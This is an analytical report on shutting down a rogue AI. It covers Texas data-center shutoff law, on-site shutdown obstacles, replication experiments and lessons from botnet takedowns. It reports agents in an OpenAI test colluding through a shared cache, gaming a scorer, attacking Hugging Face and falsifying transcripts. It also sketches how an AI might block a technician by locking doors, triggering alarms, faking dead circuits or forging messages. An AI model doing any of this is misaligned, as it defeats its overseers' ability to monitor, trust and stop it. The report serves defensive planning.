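Texas Senate Bill 6, a law about power shortages that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, is perhaps the closest thing in law to an outside off switch for data centers. According to a summary at the time in the trade publication Utility Dive, customers of 75 megawatts or more that connect to the Texas grid from January 2026 must install shutoff equipment, which utilities may use in an emergency.

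The enacted text, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, is a little different. It applies the 75-megawatt threshold to its standards for connecting large customers and to a voluntary program that pays them to reduce demand. The clause on shutoff equipment has no megawatt threshold and covers customers that take power at transmission voltage and connect after December 31, 2025, except for certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities. A big new data center on the Texas grid would normally be covered whether or not the threshold applied.

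The law provides for this equipment to cut demand during "firm load shed", when electricity is short and grid operators cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. A utility would need some other legal authority to use the equipment against a rogue AI in a data center while the grid had power to spare.

By the summer of 2026 the shutoff clause still had no working rules. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, must ensure that each utility writes a protocol for disconnecting these customers. ERCOT's *89th Legislative Session* (2026), a progress report from August, lists that task as not started. ERCOT was waiting for the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, to decide whether data centers need more breakers than ERCOT's planning guide already requires. It expected the commission's project to run until November.

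Other parts of the law were further along. In March 2026, the commission finished its rule on data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. In early September, ERCOT's *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) invited comments on how ERCOT would order those sites, and sites with large backup generators, to cut their power use. The workshop was due in October, before any formal filing.

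The Armstrong County case shows how such an order would work. In July 2026 the commission approved the data center's connection on condition that the center could cut its entire demand within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction. According to Utility Dive, this includes physically disconnecting it at the breaker if necessary, and ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

The equipment's one advantage against a rogue AI would be that a utility could disconnect a single data center without blacking out the neighborhood or getting the owner's consent, although the law asks the utility to confer with the customer where feasible. Disconnection would stop a site that had no backup power or whose staff had already disabled the generators. Any other site would keep running until its fuel ran out, and police could make refueling less likely by turning away fuel trucks.

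Cutting grid power would not stop a site with full fuel tanks and its own generators. The legislature wasn't trying to stop such sites, since a data center running on its own diesel no longer adds to a power shortage. Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT tell large customers with substantial backup to either run their generators or cut their demand. The rules may encourage companies to build sites that are harder to stop from outside. Chris Talley, co-founder of the energy company GridTracker, told Utility Dive that the Armstrong County order in effect requires a data center in that position to have full backup, meaning enough to run off the grid for a meaningful time. He called this an untested assumption. White & Case likewise suggests that mandatory 30-minute shutdowns could encourage long-duration batteries and sites with no grid connection.

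ERCOT's *New Market Facing Functionalities* (2026) describes a tool that sends electronic instructions to selected large customers, starting with those that share a connection with a power plant. If the network were down, ERCOT would have to reach the site or its utility another way.

Texas has one broader power that might apply. Under July 2026 rules on how large customers must behave during grid disturbances, ERCOT can order a customer off the grid, and keep it off, if its continued operation poses an imminent risk to reliability. Utility Dive attributes this reading to Kenteel Engineering. An AI that made its servers' power demand swing wildly to damage the grid would presumably meet that test, but one that quietly rented machines and copied itself would not.

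### What someone on the site needs

Suppose the network is down and a technician is alone in a data center where a copy of a rogue AI is running. To shut the site down, the technician needs access to the electrical rooms, controls that work by hand, the authority to use them and a reason to do so. No one has observed an AI trying to prevent such a shutdown, so how it might undermine each of these requirements has to be inferred from how data centers work.

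Most data centers have electronic locks, and an AI that controlled them could make a technician's badge useless. Building codes generally require that people can get out of a room when the electronics fail, but not that they can get in. Staff could still get in with mechanical keys if someone on site has keys that fit the electrical rooms. Otherwise they would have to force a door, which they could probably do, though it might take a while. It might be easier for the AI to empty the building. If it could set off the fire alarm, or the warning that comes before a room fills with fire-suppressing gas, the staff would leave, as they are trained to do.

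Manual controls are the technician's biggest advantage. Large circuit breakers usually have a mechanical button or lever that opens them without a computer signal. Electricians routinely padlock a breaker open before they work on a circuit, and software cannot close it while the padlock is on. Generators usually have a stop button on the engine and a valve on the fuel line.

An AI in the building's control system could restart anything that the staff had stopped but not locked. It could also show a live circuit as dead on their screens, so they would leave thinking the shutdown was complete. A handheld meter would reveal that the circuit was still live, as would the sound of the server fans running.

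Even if the breakers work, the people on duty may not be able to open them safely by hand. NERC found that some sites stay on backup power until somebody transfers them back, which suggests that staff already operate this equipment themselves. But they may do it from a control screen and never have practiced using the manual handle. Opening high-voltage equipment by hand can injure or kill an untrained person, so a security guard alone at night could be the wrong person to send, even with every key in the building.

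Authority is harder to get. A technician's employer may forbid cutting power to customers' servers without a manager's approval, and the manager may be unreachable while the network is down. A shutdown can also do damage. In the Armstrong County case, the developer, Crusoe, argued that even a 30-minute shutdown could cause hardware failures across clusters of servers and lose data. The commission replied, in effect, that Crusoe had accepted that risk in return for a faster connection. A technician who might have to answer for such losses would probably hesitate, and an AI could add to the hesitation by forging a message from the manager saying the problem is over.

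If any technician could cut the power on suspicion, an AI could invent emergencies to get healthy sites shut down, including ones that the defenders rely on. An employer can limit both this risk and the risk that a technician fails to act by deciding in advance, for example in a standing order, who may act and on what evidence.

The technician is least likely to have a reason to act. From the electrical room, a rack that hosts a rogue AI looks the same as one that runs a customer's chatbot. A technician who sees the network fail doesn't know why, and the cause is usually ordinary, such as a broken cable or a bad software update. An AI that controlled the building's systems would have good reason to leave them alone, since a door that won't open or a generator that restarts by itself would alert the staff.

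### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is the best evidence so far on local action, because one organization was defending its own systems and another could have stopped the attack at its source. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what its agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the attack began.

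In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all fetched software components from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of the others there and began leaving messages in its cache. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

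Many of the messages were about how to cheat the program that scored the test. On July 11 the agents began attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and responded without knowing whose agents they were.

It is unclear how much Hugging Face's defenses contributed to ending the attack, because most of the attackers may simply have stopped running at about the same time. A large share of the agents stopped early on July 12, about a day after the attack began, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Activity on the message board fell sharply toward the end of July 13. The incident does show that a company can detect intruders, remove them and replace stolen credentials without knowing where they come from. Hugging Face had authority over its own systems, and the intrusion was reason enough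 to act.

OpenAI had access to the machines, working controls and full authority over them, but it did not know there was anything to stop. The agents' messages were in a software store that OpenAI ran. Its responders did not connect the agents with Hugging Face until July 20, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face publicly described it. By then agents had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

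More thorough monitoring might have shortened the delay, but the incident also gives a reason to be wary of records that an AI can alter. The agents extensively researched how to edit or delete the transcripts of their own work and found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. The same technique could mislead an engineer who relied on those transcripts to decide whether to stop a run.

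Defending a site and stopping an attack at its source can require different people to act. Hugging Face could not have stopped the agents even by cutting the power to every server it used. Somebody at OpenAI could presumably have stopped the attack on July 11 by ending the test, because all 700 agents were running there. If an AI had copies running at several unrelated sites, no single operator could stop them all.

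## How many sites must stop, and how close together in time?

The number of sites that must stop depends on the responders' goal. Each site they close helps slow the AI down, but to eradicate it they must close every site, because one surviving copy can start the spread again. If all the copies rely on something that a single organization supplies, that organization may be able to stop them by itself.

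### Three goals

Economists have studied the same differences in public goods, which are benefits that people share whether or not they helped provide them. In *Why Cooperate?*, Scott Barrett sorts international public goods into aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is an aggregate effort, and a review of the book notes that this effort can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to matter. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link effort because it fails unless every country takes part. Deflecting an asteroid would be a single best effort because one country with a suitable rocket could do it for everyone.

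A shutdown can be any of the three. Suppose an AI's copies are spread evenly over 50 sites, and each person who has to act does so 99 percent of the time.

| Goal | How the efforts combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the AI's computing power | Each site removes its own share | The AI loses 99 percent of its computing power on average |
| Eradicate the AI | All 50 sites must act | Success about 61 percent of the time |
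| Block an input that every copy needs | One capable actor is enough | Success 99 percent of the time |

Case A, where the AI runs on its developer's own infrastructure, is mostly a single-best-effort problem, meaning that one actor can solve it alone. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 was an example. Eradication is harder, even in case A. OpenAI, for example, overlooked one checkpoint for six days.

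In case B, the AI keeps running unless every company that hosts it shuts it down. A partial response still has some value, because an AI that has lost eight of its ten hosts has less computing power for hacking or anything else. In case C, removing the AI machine by machine is close to hopeless. If 99 percent of a million owners complied, about 10,000 copies would remain. Responders could still reduce the AI's computing power, or look for an input that the copies share.

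### The least reliable site

The 61 percent in the table is 0.99 raised to the 50th power. With 500 sites, the chance that all comply falls below 1 percent. For a 90 percent chance that all 50 sites comply, each would have to comply about 99.8 percent of the time. That would be hard to achieve with a procedure that most of the staff would be carrying out for the first time.

This calculation assumes that sites fail independently, but a faulty instruction or a network outage could stop many of them from complying at the same time. For a given average reliability, such shared failures make it more likely that every site complies. If the 50 sites always succeeded or failed together, all of them would comply 99 percent of the time, but in the remaining 1 percent the AI would keep all 50.

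A bigger worry is that the AI may choose its hosts. Suppose 49 sites are certain to comply and one has a 50 percent chance of complying. Average reliability is still 99 percent, but the chance that all 50 comply is only 50 percent. An AI that knew which site was unreliable would try to keep a copy there. Further drills at the other 49 would not make eradication more likely, so responders should focus on the least reliable site if they can identify it.

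### How quickly the survivors could recover

Regrowth occurs when the AI's surviving copies replicate to replace those that were lost. If a fraction *s* of the copies survives and their number doubles every *T*, the population returns to its old size after *T* × log₂(1/*s*). If 1 percent survive, this takes about 6.6 doublings.

| Share of copies that survives | Doublings to full recovery | If copies double every hour | If copies double every week |
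|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.3 | 3.3 hours | 23 days |
| 1 percent | 6.6 | 6.6 hours | 47 days |
| 0.01 percent | 13.3 | 13 hours | 93 days |

Raising removal from 99 to 99.99 percent leaves one-hundredth as many survivors but only doubles the AI's recovery time. Doubling the time it takes to infect each host would also double it.

The formula assumes that every copy can make more copies, that nobody removes any during the recovery, and that suitable hardware is plentiful. If defenders keep removing copies, the population shrinks only while they remove copies faster than new ones are made. If every copy faces the same constant risk of removal, shrinking the population means defenders must remove half of any group of copies in less than one doubling time.

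*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents that request permission to start more agents. If each agent makes *b* requests and each request has a probability *p* of approval, the population is sure to die out when *p* is below 1/*b*. Above that threshold it may escape, even if the system refuses most requests. At an average of three new agents per agent, an escaping population reaches 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. The same arithmetic should apply to break-ins. If a third of attempts succeed, defenders have to keep the average below three attempts per copy to be sure the population dies out.

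A fixed limit on the total number of agents also contains the population, however fast it grows. Scarce hardware could act as a looser limit. If the AI had been using 90 percent of the machines it could infect, then under logistic growth, the simplest model of growth with limited room, recovering from 1 percent of its former size would take about 10 times the initial doubling time instead of 6.6, because free machines become hard to find toward the end. But a population of a few thousand copies would be far below this limit, since the AI chips not held by the five largest owners could run more than 600,000 copies.

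### The Palisade experiment

No one has measured a doubling time for an AI spreading in the wild. The closest laboratory evidence is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from Palisade Research, a US group that studies dangerous AI abilities. In more than 1,000 trials, the researchers told AI agents to break into a server and set up a working model there, along with the harness it needed to act as an agent. They deliberately gave each server one easy flaw and no defensive software. The agent knew the server's address but had to find the flaw itself.

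Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

| Model that carried out the attack | Model that it installed | Trials that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81 percent |
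| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 percent |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33 percent |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19 percent |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33 percent |

These rates exclude trials in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 trials, so only about 15 percent of all its trials produced a copy.

In a separate test, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It spread to a server in the United States, then to one in Finland and then to one in India, with each new copy attacking the next server. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers ended the test while the last copy was still able to continue.

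Palisade also built a simulator that chains these results together and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours with Opus as the attacker, so the simulated number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. At that rate, an AI cut to 1 percent of its copies would regain its original number in under six hours.

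Palisade calls the 13,000 an upper limit, and there is good reason not to treat it as a forecast. Outside the laboratory, an AI would have to find its own targets, a step that Air and colleagues did not test. They think the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that have suitable chips, can be reached over the internet and are weak enough to break into. Their test servers also had no firewall, no intrusion alarms and nobody trying to remove the agent. A defended network might stop most attempts at the first step, and then the population might not grow at all.

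A model's size also makes it harder to copy. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too much computing. Other critics pointed out that moving such large files across a monitored network would look suspicious. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, which would take 13 hours to send over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. This objection is strong for homes and offices but weaker for AI clouds, where, as Air and colleagues note, engineers routinely move large models.

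Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the result as "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The description seems fair, but it is not very reassuring for anyone who has to shut the system down, because worms spread without any wish to survive and regrowth depends on how fast copies appear, whatever the reason.

A second experiment suggests a much slower pace. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released an AI-driven worm on an isolated test network. The network had 33 machines, all with known weaknesses, and the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of them over seven days, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). If each run began from one machine, the worm doubled about every 38 hours,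 and recovery from 1 percent would take ten or eleven days. The worm may have spread faster at first and then run short of machines it could infect, so 38 hours is only a rough average.

These doubling times differ by a factor of about 40, and both come from networks built to be vulnerable. Doubling times in real networks could be longer, or shorter if stronger models attacked several targets at once. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If removal took that long, the number of copies would grow whenever the AI could double in less than 10 days.

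### Is there an input that every copy needs?

If all the copies depend on a shared input, responders could cut it off instead of closing every site. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, lists what an AI would need to replicate, including its weights, machines to run on, and money or computing power. Nobody can withdraw weights from a copy that already has them, so the inputs responders could cut off are the machines, the money and whatever services the copies use.

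Older worms often had a weakness common to every copy. WannaCry, an example from Guan and colleagues, relied on flaws chosen in advance, so patching those flaws could halt its spread. Their own worm devises a separate attack for each target and needs no commercial AI service, so no single patch or account closure would stop it. But it depends on the few infected machines with powerful chips. Weaker devices, such as internet-connected sensors, cannot run the model themselves, so they send their queries to those machines. Disconnecting all the powerful machines would leave the others without a working model. Missing even one could still defeat the shutdown, but there are far fewer machines to reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that dividing the network into sealed-off sections, canceling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines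 and patching would still interrupt the worm's spread.

Some of the other experiments also had a shared input. The Claude and GPT agents in the Palisade tests ran on their developers' services, so Anthropic or OpenAI could have cut them off, but the Qwen copies the agents had already installed would have kept running.

In Anthropic's research on consumer devices, published on October 12, 2026, the AI's spread depended on a single server. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, spread through eight simulated Android devices, reaching all eight in four of five trials. The devices were far too small to run GLM-5.2, so it installed a much smaller model on them and directed the operation from a separate server. Switching off that server would have ended the spread,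 because none of the other open-weight models tested could complete the steps without GLM-5.2.

In another test, Anthropic ran a medium-sized model across 15 cheap television boxes. Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, so a page of text would take roughly half an hour. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Global News in *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap TVs was not a security crisis.

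Anthropic is concerned that small models will soon be able to replicate without the server. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports the company's projection that small models could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate. Case C would then no longer depend on the server, which made these tests easy to stop, but copies running at a fraction of a word per second would still spread slowly.

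### When does timing matter?

Closing one site can warn the copies at the others, which may then move, hide or spread faster. Responders might therefore want to wait until they can close every site at once. Police who dismantle criminal networks face a similar choice.

The time allowed between closures depends on how quickly the AI can react. Each copy in the Palisade tests took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If an AI could move at that speed, responders would have to close all its sites within about half an hour of it noticing the first closure. If it took a week to find a new host, they could spread the closures over several days. Agreeing on a common moment is also hard if the channels between the sites are unreliable.

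In this calculation, only the risk of warning the remaining copies could justify waiting. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies and doubles every week. Investigators have located 600 copies today and expect to know of 95 percent in a week. If they wait, there will be 2,000 copies, and they can stop all but 100. If they stop the 600 now and the search continues as before, the remaining 400 will become 800, and they can stop all but 100 of those. Acting now leaves the same number of copies at the end of the week, but far fewer run in the meantime.

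Warned by the partial shutdown, the 400 surviving copies might abandon the accounts and addresses that investigators were following. A week later, there would be 800 copies that nobody could find. Waiting would then have been better, unless the 1,000 copies did something irreversible during the extra week.

The survivors are also unlikely to be a random sample. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies better at avoiding detection will outcompete the rest. This could happen even among copies with identical weights, since some will have more careful instructions or run on hosts that attract less attention. A second round of closures may therefore remove a smaller share of the copies still running than the first did.

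In other situations the order and timing hardly matter. If the AI cannot reach new hosts, or has no spare ones to move to, it cannot replace a closed site, so closing 50 sites over a month leaves it with as few as closing them in a minute. The AI can still do harm in the meantime, which is a reason to start immediately. Case A is often like this, provided that the weights have not left the developer's machines. Closing sites simultaneously also helps little if the AI already knows that people are trying to shut it down, or has already stored its weights elsewhere.

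The case for acting early is strong during Gruetzemacher's self-exfiltration window, when the escaped AI still depends on a few identifiable machines and each day of waiting gives it time to prepare backups. Waiting makes more sense once the AI has spread and a partial shutdown would leave many copies running.

### From one data center to very many

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much they disrupt. Class 0 includes closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and, at most, disrupting a single data center. Class 1 includes shutting down large groups of machines or whole cloud regions and cutting parts of the network. Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could harm billions of people by interrupting medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher proposes moving up a class when the incident would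 do about as much damage as the stronger measures.

Gruetzemacher also expects a large gap between Class 0 and Class 1. An incident that requires closing more than one data center would probably involve many cooperating or widely distributed copies, so more than two or three sites would probably have to close.

This is a judgment not yet based on any incidents, and it depends on how quickly the AI spreads compared with how quickly someone notices. If an AI starts with one copy and nobody notices for ten days, it will have about three copies if it doubles every week and about 1,000 if it doubles every day. A jump to many sites is plausible for an AI that spreads quickly, but one that spreads slowly could well be caught at two or three. The number of sites also doesn't always determine the class, because a commercial model may run in dozens of buildings and one company can still switch it off.

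Once containment is in place, it is hard to know when to lift it. Gruetzemacher warns that the danger returns if responders lift it while the AI survives. If 1 percent of the copies survived, they would need 6.6 doublings to restore the original number, so the full danger would take time to return. But the survivors would probably be the best hidden copies, and Gruetzemacher points out that a restarted AI could have learned from its failed attempt.

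A pause also achieves little by itself. If containment freezes the AI for three months and nobody finds the remaining copies, the AI then recovers as quickly as it would have at the start, while the cost of closed sites and severed networks keeps rising. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to keep each measure against a hostile AI in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Society might not be able to sustain a Class 2 shutdown for long, however.

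### Who bears the cost?

Closing a site hurts its operator and customers, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose closing costs each of 50 operators $10 million, and each closure prevents $50 million of harm that would have fallen equally on all of them. An operator that closes pays $10 million to save itself $1 million. If all 50 close, each ends up $40 million better off, but any one of them would do better still by staying open while the others close, which economists call free riding.

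Operators should have a stronger incentive to shut down when the goal is eradication, because if one stays open, eradication fails for that operator too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be least common in weakest-link problems and most common where one person's effort is enough for everyone. Their experiments strongly confirmed this.

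Those incentives weaken as the number of sites grows. An operator's decision determines whether the shutdown succeeds only if every other operator complies. With 50 sites that are each 99 percent reliable, the chance that the other 49 all comply is 61 percent. With 500 sites, that chance falls below 1 percent, and an operator could reasonably conclude that its sacrifice would be wasted.

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link effort that free riding put at risk. *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarizes Barrett's explanation that rich countries had a clear interest in paying for the campaign, but were tempted to leave it to one another, which hindered the effort. Success remained uncertain even in the last years before the disease disappeared.

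Free riding could also affect cases that need only one actor. The review of *Why Cooperate?* warns that the world gets too little of the goods a single country could provide, because governments would rather leave the cost to another country able to pay. If a cloud company and a landlord can both stop the same copy, each may wait for the other unless they have agreed in advance who acts and who pays for the losses.

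## What do joint takedowns of criminal computer networks show?

Most past joint action against software on other people's machines has targeted botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. Criminals infect each machine with a small program that contacts the controller for instructions, and most owners never notice it. The criminals use the network to send spam, steal banking passwords or flood websites with traffic.

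Botnet takedowns are the closest tested parallel to halting a rogue AI in case C, where the copies run on privately owned machines in many countries. In a takedown, no one can reach all the machines alone, and the botnet's operators are trying to keep it running.

But a takedown usually cuts infected machines off from their controller without removing the program that infected them. This is done by seizing the controller's servers or by redirecting the machines to a harmless server, which is called sinkholing. The program can still receive commands if a controller reaches it again, so the takedown only contains the network. Eradicating it would require cleaning every machine.

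### Conficker

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, the number of infected computers probing one research network rose overnight from about 3,000 an hour to 115,000. A year later the worm was on at least five million machines.

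Each day, every infected machine generated the same new list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could generate the list too, register one of the names and wait for the machines to connect. Researchers worked out the method and began registering the names first. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) points out that the defenders had to block every name every day, because the attackers needed only one. The defenders also could not use the names to send their own commands, because the worm accepted only updates that carried its author's cryptographic signature.

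At first a small company called Support Intelligence registered the names, largely at its own expense. A similar effort against another botnet, Srizbi, had recently failed. The security firm FireEye kept Srizbi's authors out for about two weeks, but it could not afford to continue, and the authors regained control.

The wider coalition formed quickly. Its mailing list started on January 28, 2009, its core members met in Atlanta on February 3, and by February 12 they had registered every Conficker domain name for the next ten days. The group could still be small because the names had only eight endings, such as .com and .cn. A registry keeps the list of names for each ending, and three companies ran the registries for five of the eight. China's registry also agreed, more readily than the group had expected.

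The author responded within days. A version released on February 16 could update without contacting any of the domains. Another, identified later that month, would start generating 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings on April 1. Most of the new endings belonged to individual countries, so the group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, made many of the requests for registries to block the Conficker worm's domain names. In ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) reports that some of ICANN's contact details for registries were wrong and that certain registries would not block names without a court order. The worm generated a new list of names every day, so even a one-day wait for a court could leave some of them unblocked.

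A rough calculation suggests that one registry's refusal could have undone the work of a hundred others, if the author was willing to pay for a few hundred names. Each machine would try 500 of the 50,000 names, so if the author registered a single name, about 1 percent of the machines would find it on a given day. An average registry's share was about 455 names. If one such registry refused and the author registered all 455, the proportion of machines that would find at least one is 1 − (1 − 455/50,000)^500, or about 99 percent, assuming that the machines chose names at random.

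Most registries cooperated, though a few said their countries' rules prevented them. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders still blocked all the domains on April 1, and that nothing happened that day. A week later the malware's author updated the infected machines anyway, using a feature that let them pass files directly to one another. The update advertised fake antivirus software, and Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought it.

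In March the group missed two or three of the thousands of names it had to block, and nearly a million machines moved to the new version despite its efforts. The Rendon review, which gives both figures for the missed names, attributes most of the misses to human error. Many members were volunteers with full-time jobs, and nobody could give them orders. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of the law on halting AI, quotes one participant's remark that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do, because they'd quit."

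Cleaning the infected machines went worst. Piscitello cites an estimate of about seven million infected systems in October 2009, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected after six years, long after the attackers had abandoned them. If the two counts are comparable, the number halved only about every 21 months. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how fast the infections disappeared. The Register (2015) reported that about 284,000 of the remaining machines also carried the software of a second botnet, GameOver Zeus.

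### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus, which appeared around September 2011, stole banking passwords. Its infected machines passed commands and stolen data through one another, so police could not stop it by seizing one central server. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the takedown in June 2014 in *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, which estimates that the network included 500,000 to 1 million computers, about a quarter of them in the United States, and caused more than $100 million in losses.

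One federal court in Pittsburgh provided the legal authority. Its orders let investigators redirect the machines' requests for instructions to substitute servers. The FBI could also record the addresses of the machines that contacted those servers and share the addresses with emergency response teams in other countries, which could help the owners remove the malware.

Many more people were needed to carry out the operation. Police from 12 countries, including the United States, took part, along with Europol's cybercrime center. Two security companies gave technical help, and the announcement lists 13 other companies and organizations that assisted, including Afilias and Neustar, two of the registry operators that had helped block Conficker. The preparation took less than three years, since the botnet was no older than that. The redirection probably had to reach most of the network at about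 the same time, because any machines the criminals still controlled could have passed new instructions to the rest.

In a separate action, police seized the servers behind Cryptolocker, a program that locked victims' files and demanded payment. It had infected more than 234,000 computers by April 2014. Police could use this more conventional method because Cryptolocker depended on central servers.

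American prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they described as an administrator of GameOver Zeus, but he remained free in Russia for years. The year after the takedown, Asghari and colleagues called it more of a "tug of war" than a definitive end to the network.

### TrickBot, Emotet and DanaBot

In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia against TrickBot, a botnet that had infected more than a million devices since 2016. Working with several security and telecommunications companies, Microsoft identified 69 control servers and disabled 62 of them. The operators tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled 58 of those. Within about a week Microsoft had disabled 94 percent of the servers it knew of, but TrickBot survived.

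The police operation against Emotet, another large botnet, was more thorough, and few botnet takedowns have come closer to eradication. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over several hundred servers in one coordinated action, which left the operators little chance to bring in replacements the way TrickBot's operators had. Police then used Emotet's update system to send the infected machines a file that would uninstall the malware in April.

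Emotet returned in November 2021, when machines infected with TrickBot began installing it. The eight countries had carried out their Emotet takedown well, but an incomplete takedown of TrickBot by others had left the criminals a way to rebuild.

A more recent operation had a similar result. In May 2025, seven countries took about 300 servers and 650 domains offline in a round of Operation Endgame, a continuing campaign that Europol coordinates. One target was DanaBot, malware that had infected more than 300,000 computers, but a new version was in use by November.

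### Why some takedowns needed more parties

| Takedown | Who had to act | Did they have to act together? | Did the network return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, first version blocked, 2009 | A few registries and volunteers | Yes, every day | The author updated nearly a million machines |
| Conficker, later version, 2009 | Registries in more than 100 countries | Yes, every day | The author went around the block within a week |
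| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | One court, police from 12 countries, about 15 companies | Probably | Partly |
| TrickBot, 2020 | One court, Microsoft and a few partners | No, but replacements appeared within days | It never fully stopped |
| Emotet, 2021 | Authorities in eight countries | Yes | After ten months |
| DanaBot, 2025 | Authorities in seven countries and their partners | Yes, for the main action | After about six months |

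The number of parties needed for a takedown depended on how the machines received their orders and hardly at all on how many machines there were. TrickBot and the later version of Conficker each had roughly a million machines. One court order was enough to disrupt TrickBot, but Conficker required the cooperation of registries all over the world. The set of parties sufficient to shut down a distributed AI likewise depends on how its machines receive orders, and hardly at all on their number.

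Conficker also shows how easily an attacker can increase the number of organizations whose help defenders need. Within weeks, its author rewrote the program to use about 110 domain endings instead of eight. The defenders then had to persuade each new registry separately, in different languages and under different laws.

A country that stays out of a botnet takedown can do more harm by sheltering the operators than by refusing to block domains. The few registries that declined to act against Conficker made little visible difference, but operators whom police can't arrest are free to rebuild. According to *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of malware networks targeted by takedowns, the fundamental problem is that unless the takedown is complete or the operators face prosecution, they may revive the network and make it harder to take down next time. The study also cites research that found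 most takedowns had little effect after six weeks.

Private groups did much of the work in these cases, but *Zero Botnets* (2022) argues that they cannot clear the internet of botnets on their own. The Conficker group's experience supports this, because it could ask registries to block domain names but could not make the owners of millions of computers install a patch.

Still, six weeks without orders can be useful, and the Conficker group may have prevented something much worse than fake antivirus software. Several members thought the worm's author could have used it to attack critical infrastructure, and that the group's work or the publicity had discouraged this. Nobody knows what the author intended, so this is hard to test.

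### How far does the comparison apply to AI?

The biggest difference between a botnet and a rogue AI is that an infected machine does nothing useful without orders, which is mainly why botnet takedowns work. The abandoned Conficker machines sat waiting for years. A copy of a rogue AI could decide for itself what to do. Cutting it off from the other copies might stop them from coordinating, but it could keep working alone and perhaps spread.

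Defenders would then have to stop the copies host by host, and cleaning individual machines was the least successful part of the response to Conficker. But if the AI relied on a central server, as in Anthropic's tests on consumer devices, defenders could attack it in the same way as a botnet.

Defenders would have an advantage against a large AI model that they did not have against Conficker, because the model needs more powerful hardware. Conficker ran on ordinary Windows computers and limited its use of processing power and bandwidth so that owners would not notice it. A large model cannot run on so little, and most of the machines still infected with Conficker after six years could not have run one at all. If an AI broke into a million machines and only 1 percent had suitable chips, defenders could remove every running copy by cleaning those 10,000, and many would belong to companies with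 technical staff who could respond to a warning. This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve.

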